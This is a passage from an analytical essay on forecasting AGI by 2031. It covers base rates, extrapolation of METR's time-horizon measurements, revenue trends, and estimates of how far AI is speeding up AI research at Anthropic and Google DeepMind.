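Muehlhauser (2016) concluded from the original sources that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but the best-known examples are often exaggerated. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence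 in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years.

Sceptics most often cite Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 dated predictions and found that about a third of the experts put AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they wrote. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and the 15 predictions that had already failed.

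Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts is based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, but they thought it recorded whether the person was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

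Their comparison with failed predictions has a different problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Short forecasts fail sooner, so any collection of failures contains too many of them. For example, by 2012 a 1990 forecast of "within 20 years" had failed, while one of "within 60 years" was still open. The clustering remained when Armstrong redid the analysis, with 36% of all the predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead.

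Public statements also come from an unusual sample, because people with a striking forecast are more likely to announce it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, shows that surveys of similar people tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do.

Applying the rule of succession to the 15 failures gives the next such prediction a 1 in 17 chance of coming true, or about 6%. This doesn't support the 6.6%. All 15 predictions failed because AGI hadn't arrived, and the count of 70 years already uses that fact. Some pessimists have been wrong too. In a talk about the study, Armstrong noted that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had claimed, nine years after Dartmouth, that AI had nearly reached its limits. Armstrong advised widening the error bars, which should make a forecaster wary of both 1% and 90%.

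### The burden of proof

Many people feel that a claim as large as transformative AI needs exceptional evidence. Karnofsky had the same reaction at first and tried to find the reasoning behind it. A founder who says a startup will be the next Google has to explain what sets it apart from the huge number of startups that won't be. In one version of the argument about AI, humanity's past and future might add up to between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, only one of which can be the most important. The chance that it is this century therefore starts between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance starts below 1 in 10 million.

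Karnofsky replies that this century shouldn't be treated as one picked at random, because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. He grants that such adjustments raise the starting probability only to about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of his own estimate, so some burden of proof remains. But Davidson's method gives 8% by 2036 using almost no information about AI itself, and Karnofsky's 2021 estimate was only somewhat higher, at more than 10%. If Davidson's figure is the starting point, the evidence about AI has to justify only a fairly small increase.

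However, Karnofsky was defending forecasts over several decades, and the reply is weaker for a five-year window. He found the argument from steady economic growth reasonable enough to make him sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to justify a given change in probability. To move from 1.3% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 74 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2031 as if it isn't. Starting from 6.6%, evidence 14 times as likely is enough, while starting from 1 in 1,000 requires evidence 999 times as likely. A factor of 74 is large but not unheard of. If a medical test catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, a positive result is 95 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone healthy. Evidence about AI is rarely that clear, and a forecaster can easily count the same piece twice.

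### How much weight a base rate deserves

The five-year figures above range from 0.1% to 15.6% because they differ in what they count and when they start counting, not because of any disagreement about what AI can do. Davidson uses several reference classes and weights each by its relevance. This is better than picking one, but the weights are also a matter of judgement. It helps to match the class to the event. For example, the slow spread of electricity is good evidence about economic effects but poor evidence about when a laboratory will build AGI.

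A base rate also leaves out how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. He suggested assuming no AGI by 2025, which cut his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. As of December 2026, the omission probably makes the figures too low, because AI can do far more than it could in 2021.

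Davidson regards a base rate as less useful when people can measure progress towards a goal, or when clear signs would appear well before it. Both conditions now apply, at least in part, to AGI, so a base rate of 1% to 7% for AGI by 2031 should have little influence on the final estimate unless the direct evidence turns out to be weak. A base rate should count for more in a forecast of a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, where there are still few direct signs of change. Writing down the base rate first is useful in either case, because a forecaster who starts at 1.3% and ends at 50% should be able to name the observations that justify a 74-fold increase in the odds.

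## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

A trend forecast, unlike a base rate, starts from what AI can already do. The forecaster takes a measure that has grown steadily and projects it forward to estimate when it will pass a chosen target. The most popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, published the first chart of time horizons in March 2025. By April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors were studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was tapering off or accelerating.

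Ordinary benchmarks make poor trend lines because models soon reach the top score. Researchers then write a harder test, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. METR solved this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long each task takes a person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

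*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. In one of the longer ones, a programmer has eight hours to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

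METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without usable human times, the researchers estimated the length. Each AI model had tools such as a command line and attempted every task about eight times. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

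For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the curve gives the chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit estimates h and β. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. For the models of early 2025, it was a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

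Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, which makes β about 0.86. The curve then implies a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task, 74% on an eight-hour task, 17% on a month's work and 2% on a year's work. An employer who needed 99% reliability could use the model only for tasks of up to about eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and one broken task could distort the result.

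METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

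### From a trend to a date

The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and found that they had doubled every 207 days (about seven months). The newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

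To find when the horizon will reach a target, count the doublings needed and multiply by the doubling time:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present)

A month's work is about 167 hours, and a year's work is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours, it takes 2.63 doublings to reach a month and 6.21 to reach a year.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
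| Work-month (167 hours) | 9.5 months: September 2027 | 18.4 months: June 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 22.4 months: October 2028 | 43.5 months: July 2030 |

At either rate, the time horizon reaches a work-year well before December 2031. It would take longer only if the doubling time averaged more than about ten months, which is longer than in either trend. So a forecaster with a five-year window can spend less time on which rate is right and more on whether AI with a work-year horizon would be transformative.

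### The long trend or the recent one

The choice of rate matters for nearer deadlines. A seven-month doubling time multiplies horizons by about 3.3 a year, and a 3.6-month one by about 10. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* raised the median forecast to 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, but this still proved too low.

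A trend measured over a long period uses more data and averages out lucky years. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues suspected a speed-up because o3 lay well above their trend line, but they put little confidence in the faster rate because they had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days for models since 2023. The November figure is about 110 days.

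*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a reason to expect the old rate to return. It attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their computing power does. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown, although a line fitted to many models would be slow to reveal one.

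The two ends of the recent period give a rough check on the doubling time. Over the 20 months from March 2025, the best horizon rose from about one hour to 27 hours. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This figure is approximate because the tasks changed in between, but it is much closer to the fast rate than to the slow one.

Forecasters can also check the rate against a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI found a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an article on Ramez Naam's website (November 2026), gives a rule of thumb that five ECI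 points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The two rates therefore imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively. This supports the fast rate, but less than a separate measure would, because the index also consists largely of tests that are easy to mark.

The answer also depends on whose models the forecaster includes. METR estimated that the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so someone with access only to public models would see a slower trend. If AI is causing some of the acceleration, the years before 2024 are a poor guide to the next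 five, and forecasters should give the recent trend most of the weight.

### Objections to the graph

*The latest AI scaling graph*, published in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter in May 2025, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but argues that human time is a flawed measure of a problem's difficulty, because computers can easily do some work that takes people a long time and struggle with some that people do quickly. Yet across METR's tasks, human time predicts AI success fairly well, accounting for 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. It is a much weaker predictor of how a particular model will do on a particular task, as GPT-5's results show. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also finds the trend strikingly clear, but accepts that human time can't explain every improvement in AI.

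Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks and its measurements of how long humans take to complete them. Real work often involves other people, scarce resources, changing conditions and mistakes that are hard to undo, and METR's tasks mostly don't. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin also checked 35 of the task groups in METR's main collection and found that 21 contained tasks or solutions available online, which models could have memorised. The human times came from only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded working slowly, though it also paid bonuses for speed.

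METR had acknowledged much of this. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. They also tested models on a few recent jobs from METR's software projects, which the models couldn't have memorised. METR's regular programmers finished these jobs 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. The models performed as the contractors' times predicted, so a "two-hour task" takes a capable newcomer two hours and someone who knows the project perhaps 10 or 20 minutes.

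The estimates are also statistically noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported in April that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had succeeded at nearly all the tasks, so the few it failed strongly affected the estimate. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, so it built the harder set used for the 27-hour figure.

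Errors in the level of the horizon distort a forecast less than errors in its growth rate. If every horizon is overstated by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same and the target date becomes later by the doubling time × log₂(factor). A tenfold error delays the date by 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. The table applies this to the work-year target, assuming for illustration that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one and that an experienced insider works ten times as fast as METR's contractors.

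| Present horizon | Work-year at 3.6 months | Work-year at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (50% success, newcomer's time) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 5.4 hours (80% success, newcomer's time) | June 2029 | November 2031 |
| 2.7 hours (50% success, insider's time) | September 2029 | June 2032 |
| 0.54 hours (80% success, insider's time) | June 2030 | October 2033 |

All four versions fall within the five-year window at the fast rate, but only two do at the slow rate.

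The growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from 29 November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were handled. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the growth rate. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones, and the trend would look slower than it is. The way researchers estimate human time can also change the doubling time a great deal. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimated times, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, half what their own tasks gave for the same period.

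### Would a work-year horizon be transformative?

Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because of an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He reasoned that an AI could write large applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries if it outperformed most knowledgeable people who had a month to do any given task. New employees also often need about a month to become useful, so such an AI could learn a job as they do. On this view, a work-year horizon would be more than enough for transformative AI. But Ngo was describing an AI that could do every kind of month-long task, and METR's trend covers only software and research tasks.

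METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI's horizon in some field is 1,000 times shorter than in software. Reaching software's present level would take ten doublings, or three years at the fast rate and nearly six at the slow one. AI's horizon in that field would then reach a work-year in September 2031 at the fast rate or in 2036 at the slow one. The choice of rate therefore matters if a forecaster's definition of transformative AI requires it to master most kinds of work.

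Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that horizons are also far longer on tasks whose results are easy to check. A program can try thousands of solutions to such a task and keep the one that passes, and developers can use the same check to train the model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

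Epoch AI tested the link more directly by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the context and use the tools that an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

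In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The six models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered.

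The test has only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so it is weak evidence about the wider economy. The leading score also rose by 17 points in about a month and could soon reach the standard. But the test does show that a model can top the index and still produce work that a manager would send back. A model could also average 82% and fail every job, because one serious error may make a report useless even if the rest is good.

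*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on OpenAI researchers' everyday tasks rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's rate on the longer tasks was higher than March's on the shorter ones, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which makes the trend less certain.

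As an illustration, fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, and at that rate the horizon would reach a work-year in late 2030. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16, and at that pace would take some 20 years to reach a work-year. That projection is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

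*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches similar figures using a different method: about 16 minutes at 80% success inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes inside Google. Projections from the capabilities index were 33 and 41 times longer, and the article argues that the gap is growing. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 18 months, but a growing gap would mean that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work at high reliability. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had grown at about the same rate, though commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed early in 2026 that the 80% horizons had begun to lag. If that continues, the reliability a job requires will affect forecasts more than whether the doubling time is 3.6 or 7 months.

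To turn this into a probability, a forecaster needs the chance that AI reaches the horizon in time and the chance that, if it does, transformative AI follows by the deadline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first chance is 85% and that transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving some other way if the horizon isn't reached. If the second chance is 20%, the total is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 18%. If the second chance is 70%, the total is about 60%. If the second chance stays at 40%, raising the first from 75% to 95% raises the total only from 31% to 38%.

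### What could bend the curve

According to *METR Time Horizons*, the computing power used to train leading models has grown three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons grew about as fast before 2024. Another five years of this growth would multiply computing power by 240 to 1,000. The post argues that continuing after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so growth would have to slow. If computing power grows only three- to fourfold a year, companies must also keep improving their methods for horizons to keep growing tenfold a year.

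A slowdown late in the window would have little effect on the work-year date. If horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that, they would still reach a work-year in January 2032, just after the deadline. At the fast rate, they would have passed a work-year before the slowdown began.

Energy could become a constraint sooner. If computing power grew 3.5-fold a year and chips became 1.4 times as efficient each year, both made-up but plausible rates, the electricity needed would grow 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 100-fold in five years. A company that used one gigawatt for training in 2026 would need almost 100 gigawatts in 2031, about a fifth of the average electricity use of the United States. Companies would have to find much more efficient chips or methods, or accept slower growth.

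Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of tasks with clear results. A model can attempt a ten-minute programming problem many times a day and have each attempt scored, but a year-long project takes a great deal of computation to produce one score. Where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, there may be no reliable way to score the work. Developers might avoid this problem if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, as they seem to have done so far in software.

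The cost of running AI affects how widely people use it more than it affects what AI can do. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at public prices, up 62% from September. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's staff. Few employers outside AI research would pay $600,000 a year to assist one person, so falling prices matter for a forecast of economic effects even if AI is already capable enough.

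The curve could also bend upwards. Kwa and colleagues expected growth to speed up with better training for long tasks and, eventually, the automation of AI research. They also noted that an AGI might have an infinite time horizon. An upward bend may be hard to detect, because measuring performance on such long tasks will probably become impractical first. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its original testers, one human attempt at a work-year task would cost $100,000 to $200,000 before bonuses. It would also take a year, by which time the AI models that METR wanted to test would be out of date.

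### Revenue as a second trend

Revenue is a useful second trend because customers judge models by their own standards, not by performance on METR's tasks. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that AI companies' revenue was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, close to the growth rate of time horizons. The post describes the similarity as slightly suspicious but probably a coincidence, so the similarity shouldn't count as confirmation of METR's trend.

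AI companies' revenue can't grow tenfold a year for five years. If it started at $50 billion a year, a round number for illustration, it would reach $100 trillion in 3.3 years. That is not far below the output of the whole world economy, so the economy would already have been transformed. Threefold annual growth would bring revenue to about $12 trillion after five years, an enormous change that could still fall short of an industrial revolution. Doubling every year would bring it to $1.6 trillion, which would look more like the rise of another large industry.

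Revenue doesn't always track capability, so it is better evidence about AI's economic effects than about when a laboratory will first build AGI. It can rise because companies find new customers for the same abilities, and it can lag behind capability while employers negotiate contracts and reorganise work. Price cuts can also hold it down even as use grows. If time horizons keep doubling every few months while revenue growth slows to a doubling each year, a forecaster should lower their estimate of the chance that a work-year horizon will transform the economy by 2031, but needn't lower their estimate of the chance that AI reaches that horizon.

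## Estimating how far AI speeds up AI research

People did nearly all the research behind past trends in AI capability. If AI does a growing share of it, capability may improve faster than those trends suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's recent findings, describes a feedback loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next, more capable model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), although some people reserve the term for AI that designs its successor with no human help.

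Forecasts of AGI within five years depend heavily on this loop. Suppose AGI requires another 15 years of progress at the old rate. Without a speed-up, it arrives in December 2041. If the pace doubles once and stays there, AGI arrives in mid-2034, still outside the five-year window. But if the pace doubles every year, the next four years bring one, two, four and eight years' worth of progress, and AGI arrives in December 2030. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how much AI speeds up research today and how fast that speed-up is growing.

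### Three kinds of speed-up

Someone who claims that AI makes research "four times faster" may mean that one worker finishes certain tasks faster, that all of a company's research labour has become more productive, or that the company's models are improving faster. These three speedups can differ several-fold, and people often quote one as if it were another.

Claims about individual workers tend to be the largest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because counting lines ignores quality. A gain in one activity also produces a smaller gain across the whole job. If an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of a week, so the engineer is about 1.8 times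 as productive.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a measure of how much AI speeds up all research labour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. AI provides a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI and without getting tired. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in April 2026, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company's AI was providing a fourfold acceleration by this definition.

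The pace of capability progress rises by much less than labour does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Capability depends on the computing power used for training and on how efficiently algorithms use it. AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than the total. If s is the share of past progress that came from better algorithms, then multiplying the overall pace by a requires multiplying algorithmic progress by

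x = 1 + (a − 1)/s

If the pace doubles, x is 2.5 when algorithms account for two-thirds of past progress and 3 when they account for half. These values match Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, and uses a standard economic formula (Cobb–Douglas) in which algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment computing power. Under this formula, doubling or tripling the pace of progress through labour alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, sustaining a doubled pace takes ever more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic would now need a tenfold labour speed-up to sustain it.

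By the same arithmetic, if AI doubles the productivity of all research labour, algorithmic progress becomes 1.41 times as fast, but overall AI progress becomes only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This gain fades as ideas get harder to find, unless the AI keeps improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence except company statements until 5 November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 people working full-time. METR's researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but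 Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

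In the same assessment, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part at the start, in late 2025. 80,000 Hours gives some of the reasoning behind this guess. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

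Employees told METR that AI was still mainly an assistant. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so on these figures AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. Lifland and colleagues use this number in their forecasts. It surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's own staff had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on computing power.

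Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires a pace at least twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its August risk report, the company said the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which is below 2 but well within the margin of error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in a later filing that it had crossed it.

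### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic could redact anything it had not already made public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

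So outsiders have to accept the twofold figure partly on the word of METR, which was well placed to judge it. METR's word is more credible because it had no financial stake in a high number and had not expected one. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team disagreed about it.

The assessment includes informal Slack polls in which employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the whole company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic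 report, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

Cotra is surprised by how well the 12-fold reports match her tenfold estimate, but the match is less impressive than it looks because the pace of progress isn't very sensitive to the labour figure. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the formula above gives an overall pace of 2.2 to 2.6 times the old one for a 12-fold labour speed-up, and 1.7 to 2.0 times for a sixfold speed-up. The reports would therefore still fit METR's range even if employees were exaggerating twofold.

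The benchmark result has held up better, though it depends on what is included. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative analyses, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make part of the rise illusory, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

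Toby Ord reaches 1.4 with a different argument. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump leaves a smaller change in the underlying slope. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic didn't allow it to publish. The reply is fair, but it gives readers who can't see that evidence little help in choosing between 1.4 and 2.

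*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a more awkward objection. The scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have done so later.

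A late start on reasoning training would raise Anthropic's pace only once, while automation should keep raising it and should soon do the same for other companies with comparable AI. OpenAI's own index has risen only a little faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI's has since late 2024, which slightly favours nostalgebraist's explanation. However, the two indices aren't identical, and METR's 80% claim is about the causes at work in October 2026, not those that started the rise.

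The acceleration in all these measurements may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani explain in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI has improved far more slowly on real work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark forecasts imply. It uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether messy work there sped up along with the index. The index could also understate the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that AI's scores on maths benchmarks have barely accelerated, although AI has begun to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

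A cautious reader could accept an overall acceleration of 1.4 and attribute half of the increase to AI, which gives an AI-driven pace of 1.2 instead of 1.7. Both estimates are compatible with what Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR's access is a reason to give 1.7 more weight, but not enough to ignore 1.2.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

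In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors.

The remark doesn't necessarily contradict the report. If Google DeepMind's researchers had become twice as productive, its overall pace would have risen by only 20% to 30%, which would be hard to see in an index based on a handful of models. AI can also do a lot of useful work without raising the pace, if that work only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Or the company may have changed its mind in six weeks, as many forecasters did. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October report deserves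 more weight until Google DeepMind publishes new figures.

Google DeepMind's steady pace matters less than what happens at the leading company when forecasting when the first company will reach a milestone. But it is evidence about why Anthropic accelerated. If two companies have AI of similar ability and write most of their code with it, but only one speeds up, then either that company uses its AI much better or something else also contributed to the speedup.

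### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built the most detailed public model of this feedback, the AI Futures Model. It simulates thousands of futures under different assumptions, and each one passes through three stages.

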